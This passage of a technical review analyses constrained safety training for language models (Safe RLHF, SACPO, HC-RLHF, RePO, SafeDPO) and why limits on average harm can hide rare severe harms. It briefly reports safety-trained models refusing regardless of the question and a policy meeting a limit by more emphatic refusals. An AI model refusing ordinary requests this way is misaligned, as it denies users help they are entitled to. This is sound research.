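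They tested the method on Alpaca-7B by requiring its average safety score to exceed the reference policy's by 3 to 9 points. Each adjustment of λ used 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. Computing λ once tended to miss the smaller targets and overshoot the larger ones, while adjusting it repeatedly came closer to all of them. A second experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, required improvements in both harmlessness and humour. The model generally met both requirements across 14 combinations. Its helpfulness rose by 1.11 when both required improvements were 0.2, but fell by 0.02 when both were 1.0.

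The Alpaca experiment used the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation, so its results are evidence that the optimisation works, but not that people would find the responses safer.

A developer who only needs to know whether a finished model meets the limit doesn't need optimisation theory. If training stopped at the wrong λ, testing the model will reveal a mean cost above the threshold, though not whether a different policy could have been more helpful at the same mean cost.

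### How many responses does a test need?

The mean of a sample differs from the true mean by chance, so a model that just passes a test may actually be slightly over the limit. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a safety margin for this. If costs always lie between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ and the $n$ test responses are independent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c] \;\le\; \bar c_n + (a_{\max}-a_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

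For 1,000 responses with costs between −10 and 10, the 95% margin is $20 \times \sqrt{\ln 20/2000}$, or about 0.77. A developer could therefore be 95% confident of meeting a limit of 0 if the sample mean were −0.77 or lower.

Student's t-test usually gives a smaller margin because it uses the measured spread instead of the full range. It assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples. The table compares the two for costs with a standard deviation of 5:

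| Test responses | Hoeffding margin | t-test margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.45 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires a range for the costs, but learned costs have no fixed upper or lower limit, so anyone using it has to justify the range they choose. The t-test can mislead if rare, very high costs make up much of the mean, because a sample may contain none of them.

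The best C-DPO policy discussed earlier had a mean cost of −0.58, with a spread of ±16.70, on five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. If that spread is a standard deviation and all 10,000 responses are independent, the 95% margin is 0.27 and the policy passes. But responses to the same prompt tend to have similar costs. In the extreme case where the five responses to each prompt count as only one independent result, the margin is 0.61 and the policy narrowly fails.

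### Building the test into training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds such a test to Safe RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses the *Seldonian framework*, which Philip Thomas, one of the paper's authors, proposed with others in 2019. A Seldonian algorithm takes a definition of unsafe behaviour and a tolerated failure probability δ, and returns either a model or "No Solution Found".

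HC-RLHF has three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train a candidate model to be helpful under a pessimistic limit, which requires the mean cost *plus* $K$ standard deviations to stay at or below the threshold τ.
3. Sample the candidate's responses to the safety prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its mean cost. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below τ, and otherwise report "No Solution Found".

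The limit in step 2 is pessimistic because training repeatedly adjusts the model using the same data, so the mean cost measured on that data tends to be too low. The factor $K$ depends on δ, the batch size and the size of the safety set. With the reported settings, $K$ is about 0.5, assuming the batch size counts all 128 responses in a training step. The training target is therefore a mean cost about half a standard deviation below the threshold.

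Using the standard deviation penalizes unusually safe responses as well as unusually harmful ones, because the penalty grows with the squared distance from the mean cost. When $K = 0.5$, making a response safer no longer helps once its cost is more than two standard deviations below the mean.

Theorem 4.2 in the paper guarantees that the probability of returning a model with a true mean cost above τ is at most δ. The algorithm can return such a model only if the upper confidence bound falls below the true mean, and the test keeps the probability of this to at most δ. The theorem uses the t-test, but Hoeffding's inequality would also work if the costs were bounded.

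δ is not the probability that a model is unsafe given that it passed. Suppose training always produced candidates slightly above the limit. With δ = 0.1, up to a tenth of them could pass the test, and every model the algorithm returned would be unsafe. The guarantee would still hold because "No Solution Found" counts as safe. After that outcome, a developer might go back to the base model, which may not have passed any test.

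Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training prompts and δ = 0.1, and none returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would produce no failures only about 4% of the time, so this result supports the guarantee. However, the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that pessimistic training worked but doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe candidate.

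In a comparison on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds tested (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. This was a single trial, so it doesn't show how often either method fails.

The extra caution did not seem to make the model less helpful. GPT-4o-mini compared responses from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 55% of the comparisons on helpfulness and lost 30%, and it won 46% on harmlessness and lost 29%. A stricter limit alone would not normally make a model more helpful. Part of the improvement may come from HC-RLHF's different reinforcement learning algorithm, which does not use PPO's critics, if the Safe RLHF baseline kept PPO.

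A more basic problem with the certificate is that Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe/unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point. The test can therefore show that the mean learned cost is probably below 0, but not that 0 separates safe responses from unsafe ones. Using Safe RLHF's cost model would largely fix this, though the guarantee would still be about the mean of a learned score.

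### When the learned score is wrong

For SACPO, Wachi and colleagues prove two bounds on the effect of errors in the learned scores. Let $\hat g$ be the learned safety score and $g^*$ the true one, whose average must be at least $b$.

The bounds rest on a *linear-score assumption*: the true reward and true safety score of a response are both weighted sums of the same numerical features of the response, and neither score exceeds $B$ in absolute value. This assumption comes from reward models, which usually compute their score with a final linear layer. But in practice training also changes the features, and nothing ensures that human judgements of harm are a weighted sum of them.

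Under this assumption, with high probability, the error for every response satisfies

$$|g^*(x,y) - \hat g(x,y)| \;\le\; \alpha\, U_g(x,y)$$

and a similar bound with $U_r$ holds for the reward. The quantity $U_g$ is small for responses whose features are common in the safety data and large for unusual ones. The constant α grows with the required confidence and, for comparison data, with the number of features.

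For comparison data, α also grows with $2 + e^B + e^{-B}$, which is about 150 when $B = 5$. This is because labellers almost always choose a response that is far better than the other, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. Comparisons also give no information about features that depend only on the prompt, because these cancel within each pair, but safe/unsafe labels can reduce that part of the uncertainty.

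The total error also depends on the multiplier. If training uses $\hat\lambda$ instead of the optimal $\lambda^*$, the combined error for a response is

$$\Gamma(x,y) = \alpha\big(U_r(x,y) + \lambda^* U_g(x,y)\big) + |\lambda^* - \hat\lambda|\,B$$

Theorem 3 then bounds how far the trained policy $\hat\pi$ can fall short of the safety limit. It applies only if the policy already passes according to the learned score, that is, if $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat g] \ge b$:

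$$b - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g^*] \;\le\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[U_g\, \exp\!\left(\frac{2\Gamma}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The right-hand side averages the possible error in the safety score over responses from the *optimal* policy and multiplies this average by an exponential factor. The factor appears because a policy's probabilities depend on $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. When β is small, a small error in the score can make the trained policy's probabilities very different from the optimal policy's.

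Theorem 2 gives a similar bound on lost penalised reward:

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\hat\pi) \;\le\; -\lambda^* b + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[(\alpha U_r + \hat\lambda B)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2\Gamma}{\beta}\right)\right] + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\Gamma}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This bound is loose even with perfect scores and the correct λ. The true loss is then zero, but the right-hand side is $\lambda^*(B - b)$.

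At β = 0.1, the value that Wachi and colleagues used when training for helpfulness first, the exponential factor is $\exp(20\Gamma)$. The last column below shows the most by which average safety could miss the limit under Theorem 3, if the reward and multiplier are exact, $\lambda^* = 1$, and the uncertainty in the safety score is Γ for every response:

| Γ | Exponential factor | Bound on the shortfall |
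|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 148 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 11,013 |

If safety scores lie between −5 and 5, the shortfall can't exceed 10, so the last two bounds are uninformative. Larger multipliers make the bounds even looser. Some of SACPO's better models used a λ of 4. If that were also the optimal value, an uncertainty of only 0.1 in the safety score would add 0.4 to Γ, producing a factor of nearly 3,000. An error in the multiplier has a similar effect. When $B = 5$, an error of 0.1 produces a factor of 22,000.

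After the first round, Safe RLHF's cost models give about 15% of responses a score with the wrong sign, so errors well above 0.1 are probably common. Wachi and colleagues conclude only that good performance requires accurate scores and a good multiplier.

A much simpler bound follows from the same assumptions. If the trained policy passes according to the learned score, then

$$b - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g^*] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat g] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g^*] \;\le\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_g]$$

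If no score is off by more than 0.5, the average can't be off by more than 0.5. The exponential factor in Theorem 3 arises only because the theorem averages over the optimal policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. The simpler bound can still be large. Training favours responses with high learned scores, and some responses score highly only because the model overrates them. These may be the unusual responses for which $U_g$ is large.

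Both bounds on the shortfall require a policy that already meets the limit on average harm. This is hard to check if SACPO's safety step uses DPO, because the score then has no defined zero.

Developers can avoid relying on a cost model in the final test by having people label a random sample of the finished model's responses. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the share of harmful responses, which lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 independent labels, the 95% margin is 3.9 percentage points. This would bound how often annotators label a response harmful, including any mistakes they make, but not how severe the harm is.

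### When the mix of prompts changes

All these bounds assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that HC-RLHF's guarantee can weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase requests to avoid detection.

The average can rise above the limit without any change in the model if the mix of prompts changes. Suppose the mean cost is −5 on ordinary prompts and +3 on attempts to obtain harmful help. If a tenth of the test prompts are such attempts, the overall mean is −4.2, far below a limit of 0. If attackers later raise that share to 70%, the mean becomes +0.6. A larger test set would not have prevented this, because it would only have estimated the original mean more precisely. Kinds of attack that were missing from the test could raise the average further.

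## Why can average harm be low while rare, severe harm remains?

Even if the cost scores are accurate, the test sample is large and users never change what they ask, a policy can meet a limit on average harm and still occasionally do severe harm. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF and SACPO on this point because both are risk-neutral.

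Average harm can be low even when a few answers are severely harmful, because many harmless answers offset them in the average. Training can also leave these rare harms in place, since a single multiplier has to control harm on every kind of prompt and the training samples contain few rare responses.

### Harmless answers cancel harmful ones

Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so a very safe answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another when costs are averaged. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this *safety compensation*. In their example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. The mean cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

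*Markov's inequality* shows how much harm an average can conceal. If a quantity is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches some value $v$ is at most its mean divided by $v$. With a larger share, those cases alone would push the mean above its actual value. Costs can be negative, but if they never fall below $-a$, then $c + a$ is never negative, and the inequality gives

$$P(c \ge h) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[c] + a}{h + a}$$

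Suppose no cost $c$ is below −10 and the mean cost is −3, the threshold for Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Then $c + 10$ is never negative and has a mean of 7. It is at least 15 for any response with a cost of 5 or more, so at most 7/15 of responses, or 46.7%, can have such a cost.

A policy can actually reach this bound. If 46.7% of its responses have a cost of +5 and the other 53.3% have a cost of −10, the mean is $2.33 - 5.33 = -3$. The table gives the bound for other levels of harm and for a much lower mean:

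| Cost of the harmful responses | Largest possible share, mean −3 | Largest possible share, mean −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 70% | 10% |
| 5 or more | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 or more | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| 100 or more | 6.4% | 0.9% |

A stricter threshold lowers these shares, but guaranteeing that at most 1% of responses have a harm score of 5 or more would require a mean score of −9.85, almost the lowest possible.

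Real policies do much better than the worst case. Peng and colleagues measured a mean cost of −12.50 for a Safe RLHF model, but 9.4% of its responses still had a positive cost, meaning they were harmful by the same measure.

Cancellation also makes mean cost a poor training target, because lowering any response's cost by 5 has the same effect on the mean, whatever its starting cost. If we read the cost as log-odds, moving a response from +5 to 0 reduces the share of annotators who would call it harmful from 99.3% to 50%, while moving one from −5 to −10 reduces that share from 0.7% to 0.005%. The first change prevents far more harm, even though the mean falls equally in both cases. A policy could therefore meet the limit partly by making its refusals more emphatic.

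An average over many topics can hide a weakness in one of them, even when scores can't be negative. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained with Safe RLHF and SACPO on 4,488 red-team prompts, 68 from each of 66 categories. Each category's score was the share of responses that an automatic classifier judged safe. The models were safer overall than the original Alpaca-7B but remained weak in some categories, especially adult content. A model could fail every prompt in one category and still score 98.5% overall.

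Beaver-v2 was the only model that was sufficiently safe in every category, and it was less helpful than the original model.

### Equal averages can hide very different harms

A developer could keep harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones by giving every harmless response a cost of 0. But the mean still wouldn't show whether the harm is spread across many responses or concentrated in a few.

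Suppose policy 1 causes harm of size 1 in 1% of its responses, and policy 2 causes harm of size 100 in one response out of 10,000. Both have an average harm of 0.01, so any limit on the average either allows both or rules out both. The Lagrange multiplier is also updated the same way for both, because the update depends only on the gap between the average and the limit, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

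The percentage of harmful responses, such as the 2.45% figure for Beaver-v3, is a worse measure in this case because it makes policy 2 look a hundred times safer than policy 1.

To describe the worst outcomes, we can sort the responses by cost. The *quantile* $Q(u)$ is the lowest cost that at least a share $u$ of the responses do not exceed:

$$Q(u) = \inf\{v : P(c \le v) \ge u\}$$

For example, $Q(0.5)$ is the median cost, and $Q(0.99)$ is the cost that only the worst 1% of responses can exceed. A high quantile like $Q(0.99)$ is also called the *value at risk*.

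A limit on a quantile can favour the wrong policy. $Q(0.999)$ is 1 for policy 1 but 0 for policy 2, because 99.99% of policy 2's responses are harmless. The quantile marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) fixes this by averaging the costs in the tail. For the worst share $\alpha$ of responses, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q(u)\,du$$

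*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) treats the mean and CVaR as weighted averages of quantiles. The mean weights every quantile equally, while CVaR puts all the weight on the highest ones. Some papers write 0.99 for the CVaR level that others write as 0.01.

For the two policies, CVaR depends heavily on the chosen share:

| Worst share of responses | CVaR, policy 1 | CVaR, policy 2 |
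|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 |

Over the worst 1% of responses, CVaR is 1 for both policies. That 1% contains all the harm either policy does, so CVaR is just the mean divided by 0.01. The policies differ only at smaller shares, and the gap reaches its full size, 1 against 100, at 0.01%. A limit on CVaR therefore helps only if the share it averages over is about as small as the share of responses with the harm it is meant to prevent. For policy 2, 1% is a hundred times too large.

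There is a second formula for CVaR, which *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses for models that generate images and similar data:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Here $\eta$ is a cut-off, and the expectation is the average amount by which costs exceed it. The value at risk is always one of the best cut-offs. For policy 2 and the worst 1%, the best cut-off is 0, and the formula gives $0 + 0.01/0.01 = 1$. For the worst 0.01%, any cut-off between 0 and 100 gives $\eta + (100 - \eta) = 100$. This version is convenient for training because it uses an ordinary average instead of sorting costs.

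### Does the spread matter if the total harm is the same?

One defense of the mean is that the two policies cause equal harm in total. Over a million responses, policy 1 causes 10,000 harms of size 1 and policy 2 causes 100 harms of size 100. If the sizes are right and harms can be added together, there is no reason to prefer either policy.

This defence requires the scores to include everything that makes severe harm worse. If a death is irreversible, or if a single disaster overwhelms institutions that could cope with many small harms, its score should already reflect that. The learned cost probably falls short, since it mostly measures how certain annotators are that a response is harmful. If policy 2's severe harm were scored 5 instead of 100, its measured mean would be 0.0005, and policy 2 would look twenty times safer than policy 1 under a limit on the mean.

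The spread can also be large in practice. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, where an agent tries to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The limit on mean cost was 25 per episode, and costs could not be negative. One algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, had a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for 73% of the total cost.

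This is only one example, and it does not involve language. The algorithm also completed little of its task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the others. In the other eight combinations of algorithm and task, the policies also exceeded the limit on the mean, so a test of the mean would have been enough to detect them.

The C-DPO language model that Liu and colleagues judged best had a mean cost of −0.58 and a spread of ±16.70. As a rough estimate, if the spread is a standard deviation and the costs follow a normal distribution, about 49% of its responses have a positive cost, and the worst 1% have an average cost of about 44. The true distribution may have a different shape, but a mean this close to zero and a spread this wide can hardly occur without many high costs.

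### One multiplier for every prompt

A policy that does severe harm on a few prompts can survive training even though the Lagrange multiplier λ penalizes each unit of measured harm. In the exact solution that Wachi and colleagues derive, the same λ applies to every prompt, and common prompts largely determine its value because they contribute most of the average.

Compare a harmful response with a safe response to the same prompt. Let $\Delta r$ be the extra reward of the harmful response and $\Delta c$ its extra cost. Training multiplies the odds of the harmful response, relative to the reference policy, by

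$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta r - \lambda\,\Delta c}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.1, the extra reward is 2 and the extra cost is 5. The outcome then depends dramatically on λ:

| λ | Exponent | The odds of the harmful response change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 3.3 million |
| 0.3 | 5 | 148 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 1 | −30 | 0.0000000000001 |

Training makes the harmful response more likely when λ is below $\Delta r / \Delta c$, which is 0.4 here, and less likely when λ is above it. In effect, under the best policy, the harm allowed by the limit occurs where each unit of harm gains the most reward.

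Safe RLHF's annotators ranked answers for helpfulness without considering law or morality, so harmful answers may earn an unusually large extra reward when a prompt asks for dangerous instructions. Preventing such answers takes a higher λ (the weight on harm) than preventing mild harm that adds little to the reward.

λ rises only if the overall mean exceeds the limit, and a rare kind of prompt barely affects the mean. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a certain dangerous type, and the policy switches from always refusing it to always giving an answer whose cost is 5 higher. The mean cost rises by $5/10{,}000 = 0.0005$.

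If costs for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 3 and β is 0.1, as in the earlier bound, the mean cost near the optimum falls at a rate of 90 per unit of λ. Raising λ by about 0.000006 would therefore bring the mean back down. It would do so by making responses to common prompts very slightly safer, while the dangerous prompts would still get harmful answers.

The change would also be too small to notice during training. For a batch of 256 independent responses whose costs have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the mean cost is about 0.31, more than 600 times the change of 0.0005.

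Low values of λ occur in practice. One threshold in the LARA experiments required a λ of only 0.07. At that value, a response with 2 more units of reward than its rival would rank higher unless its cost was at least 29 units higher. In Safe RLHF-V, λ fell to zero by the end of training.

### When the exponential protects against severe harm

The same formula is also the best argument for these methods. The probability of a response falls exponentially with its cost, so a high enough λ suppresses severe harm much more strongly than mild harm. With λ = 1 and an extra reward of 2, training favours harmful responses whose extra cost is below 2 and suppresses those with a higher extra cost. An extra cost of 3 reduces the odds by a factor of about 22,000, and an extra cost of 5 by a factor of about 10 trillion.

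Even a low λ can suppress severe harm if the cost reflects how severe the harm is. At λ = 0.1, an extra cost of 50 suppresses a response as strongly as an extra cost of 5 does at λ = 1. If training reached the exact solution and the cost model were accurate, most of the remaining harm would be mild, unless severe harm brought an exceptionally large reward. A risk-neutral objective would then produce a policy that looks fairly cautious about severe harm. Training is therefore less likely to produce policy 2 than the arithmetic alone suggests.

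But this protection depends on accurate cost scores. If the cost model gives a severe response an extra cost of 5 instead of 50, the exponent at λ = 0.1 changes from −30 to +15, and training makes the response more likely instead of nearly impossible. At λ = 1, scoring an extra cost of 5 as 1 changes the exponent from −30 to +10. Errors of this size are plausible because Safe RLHF's later cost models often got even the sign wrong.

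Trained models may also end up far from the exact solution. Some of SACPO's better models used β = 0.1 and λ = 4. In the exact solution, the extra reward and cost from the example would then give an exponent of −180, and harmful responses would practically disappear. But Tran and colleagues found weak categories in models trained with SACPO. The preference data for adult content were not especially scarce or poor, so incomplete training may be a better explanation than bad labels.

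They also tried to fix the weakness by increasing λ. They applied SACPO's two steps to Alpaca-7B, with β = 0.1 for helpfulness and several values of β/λ for safety. A smaller β/λ, which means a larger λ, made answers in the adult-content category considerably safer and had a much stronger effect than training for longer. But it often made the model less helpful, and with a very small β/λ and too much training, the model sometimes produced corrupted text.

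The model became less helpful partly because safety training made it more likely to refuse regardless of the question. After training, words that begin a refusal were more likely even when the prompt was random tokens. Tran and colleagues measured this general shift and subtracted it while the model generated its answers, which made the model more helpful without making it less safe. Some of the helpfulness lost with a large λ is therefore avoidable, but raising a single multiplier to fix one category also affects the answers to unrelated prompts.

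### Training rarely sees rare responses

The exact solution applies to all possible responses, but reinforcement learning adjusts the policy using only the responses it samples. If a harmful response has probability $p$, the chance that it is absent from $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$:

| Responses sampled | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 response | Chance of missing a 1-in-a-million response |
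|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 37% |

A response with a one-in-a-million chance of being generated is absent from 100,000 samples 90% of the time. In those cases, the cost model doesn't score it, so training doesn't penalise it directly. A service that answers ten million prompts a day would still produce such a response about ten times a day.

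The two policies have equal mean harm, but estimating it with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 10,000 responses from policy 1 and about a million from policy 2. In 37% of samples of 10,000 responses from policy 2, no response would be harmful and the measured mean would be 0. The sample mean is correct on average for both policies, but a training run would usually underestimate policy 2's harm, and occasionally overestimate it by a wide margin when the sample included a severe response.

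Safe RLHF samples only two responses to a prompt at a time. Dai and colleagues went through the prompts three times in each of the first two rounds, which gave six responses per prompt per round. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer 1% of the time, all six responses are harmless 94% of the time, ignoring changes in the policy between samples.

The sampling temperature of 1.2 helps a little, because a token that was a thousand times less likely than the most likely one becomes only about 316 times less likely. But when Dai and colleagues plotted the finished models' rewards and costs, they used greedy search, which always picks the most likely next token. This gives one typical response per prompt, so a harmful answer that appears once in a hundred attempts would not show up in those plots.

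The main way to find rare harmful responses is to attack the model deliberately. If red-team prompts raise the rate of a harmful response from one in a million to one in a thousand, 100,000 samples will contain about a hundred examples. Dai and colleagues needed red-team prompts because their models soon answered most of the existing safety prompts harmlessly.

Red-teaming also makes the average more sensitive to the harms it finds, because those harms are much more common in the training prompts than in ordinary use. It can't do this for an attack that nobody has tried. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about training on average reward, which may overlook rare but very severe toxic outputs.

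Training can make a harmful response less likely without penalising it directly, because networks generalise. A model trained to refuse instructions for one weapon may also refuse instructions for another. This is probably why a few tens of thousands of comparisons can make a model safer on prompts that were not in its training data. The calculations above show only how rarely training penalises a response directly, so they do not account for this effect.

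It is hard to predict how far this protection extends. Adult content was the main weakness, but Tran and colleagues could not have predicted this from the original model, which was not especially bad at handling it, or from the number of training examples, which was similar to that for other categories. They also removed 577 of the 26,872 training pairs, in which a classifier rated the supposedly safer response as clearly less safe. Trained with the same settings, the model became noticeably safer, but the trade-off between safety and helpfulness stayed about the same.

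## Can the limit apply to every prompt or response?

Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of zero or less, then relaxed this to a limit on the average cost. Rectified policy optimisation (RePO), which Peng and colleagues propose to counter safety compensation, restores the stricter rule by changing the penalty, and SafeDPO restores it by changing the training data. Certifiable Safe RLHF still limits the average cost.

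### Giving safe answers no credit

RePO replaces the cost with its positive part, $c^+ = \max(c, 0)$. A response with a cost of +5 still counts as 5, but one with a cost of −10 counts as 0, so it can't offset anything. The positive part is never negative, so its average is zero only if the policy never gives a harmful response. A rule about every response therefore becomes a rule about one average, $\mathbb{E}[c^+] = 0$, and the training problem is

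$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[c^+(x,y)\big]$$

Here λ is no longer an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The Slater condition requires a policy whose average positive part is below zero, and no such policy exists. There is also never a reason to lower λ, and in RePO it only rises.

In the two-response example, the positive part leaves the harmful response A with a combined score of $3 - 2\lambda$, but lowers the harmless response B's from $1 + 2\lambda$ to 1. The policy gives A with probability $\sigma(2 - 2\lambda)$:

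| λ | Share of A, ordinary cost | Share of A, positive part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 5 | practically 0 | 0.03% |

At the same λ, penalizing only the positive part of the cost allows more harm than penalizing the whole cost, because B no longer gets a bonus for being safe. A limit of 0 on the mean cost is met at λ = 0.5, when A is still half of all responses. RePO is stricter only because no finite λ brings the average positive part to zero, so λ keeps rising and A's share shrinks towards zero. Compared with the even split, a policy that always gives B lowers the mean reward from 2 to 1 and raises the KL penalty from 0 to 0.69.

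Limiting the average cost for each prompt separately would not have had this effect, because the example contains only one prompt and the policy that gives A half the time has a mean cost of 0 on it. Harmless responses can offset harmful ones to the same prompt, just as they can across prompts.

### How RePO trains

RePO keeps most of Safe RLHF's training loop. Each step does the following:

1. Sample responses to a batch of prompts, and score each with a reward model and a cost model.
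2. Train on reward alone for responses with a cost of zero or less. For the others, train on the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, divided by $1 + \lambda$.
3. Add a step size times the batch's average positive part to λ, up to a maximum.

The maximum value of λ was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. With the step size of 0.1 used for Alpaca and an average positive part of 1, λ would rise from 1 to 15 in 140 updates. Once λ reaches its maximum, the method applies a fixed penalty on harm and no longer enforces the rule exactly.

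The printed algorithm also departs from the objective in a way that Peng and colleagues do not discuss. The critic used to compute the cost advantage predicts the ordinary cost, not its positive part. If it predicts a cost of 8 for a prompt, a response with a cost of 3 is lower than predicted, so the cost term makes that response more likely even though it is harmful. The cost term does not do the same for a harmless response to that prompt, because the algorithm trains on a harmless response's reward alone.

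### Does RePO leave fewer harmful responses?

To test for compensation directly, Peng and colleagues chose three sets of training prompts, on which Alpaca-7B's mean cost started above, near and below zero respectively. On the set that started below zero, the model already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were harmful. Safe RLHF therefore had no violation to correct, and at the end of training about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still harmful, compared with only a few responses under RePO. Each experiment used five random seeds.

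This is good evidence that compensation happens in training as well as in constructed examples. It gives less support to the claim that only the positive part can fix the problem, since a stricter threshold, like the one in Safe RLHF's later rounds, might also have narrowed the gap.

For the main comparison, Peng and colleagues used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The cost model from Safe RLHF's first round scored the responses to the test prompts. GPT-4o separately judged responses to 100 of those prompts and about 400 from other safety tests. The shares of unsafe responses were:

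| Training | Alpaca-7B, cost model | Alpaca-7B, GPT-4o | Llama 3.2, cost model | Llama 3.2, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.0% | 76.3% | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 9.4% | 48.8% | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| SACPO | 19.3% | 40.5% | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| RePO | 3.9% | 28.0% | 8.5% | 31.4% |

RePO has the lowest share in every column. The cost-model columns make it look somewhat better than it is because RePO was trained against that model, but GPT-4o also ranks it first.

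The comparison with Safe RLHF does not test the positive part alone, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Alpaca-7B, they used the released Beaver-v1 instead of training a matching model. For Llama 3.2, they trained both models, but RePO's policy learning rate was two and a half times Safe RLHF's.

Harm more likely remains because training stops short of the exact solution, or doesn't carry over to new kinds of prompt, than because the penalty is weak. At λ = 15 and RePO's β of 0.05, a cost of 1 should make a response millions of times less likely in the exact solution. GPT-4o judged 6% of responses from RePO's Alpaca model unsafe on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, but 51% on prompts that invite physically dangerous everyday advice, which the 14 harm categories barely cover.

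### Forbidding harmful responses through the data

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from the same rule that no response may have a positive cost. Its exact solution is simple. Remove every harmful response from the reference policy, and reweight the rest by reward as usual:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,/\,Z(x) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

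This amounts to giving each harmful response a reward of minus infinity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a safe response then beats an unsafe one every time, however helpful the unsafe one is. SafeDPO turns an ordinary helpfulness dataset with safety labels into comparisons of this kind:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Treatment of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keep |
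| Unsafe | Safe | Swap winner and loser |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard |

DPO then trains on the result, without a cost model, a multiplier or sampling from the policy. In the two-response example, labellers would find A more helpful, but SafeDPO would make B the winner.

Most of SafeDPO's gain in harmlessness comes from the swap. When Kim and colleagues only removed the pairs with an unsafe winner, the unified cost model from Safe RLHF classified 50.5% of the trained model's responses as harmless, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO.

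SafeDPO also adds a margin Δ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The loss for such a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \Delta\right)$$

so training goes on separating the two responses long after it has ranked them correctly. The main experiments used β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. At those values, the push falls to half its full strength only when the odds of the safe response against the unsafe one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. Values of Δ from 0 to 10 worked well, but 50 made the model less helpful.

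### What SafeDPO's theorem assumes

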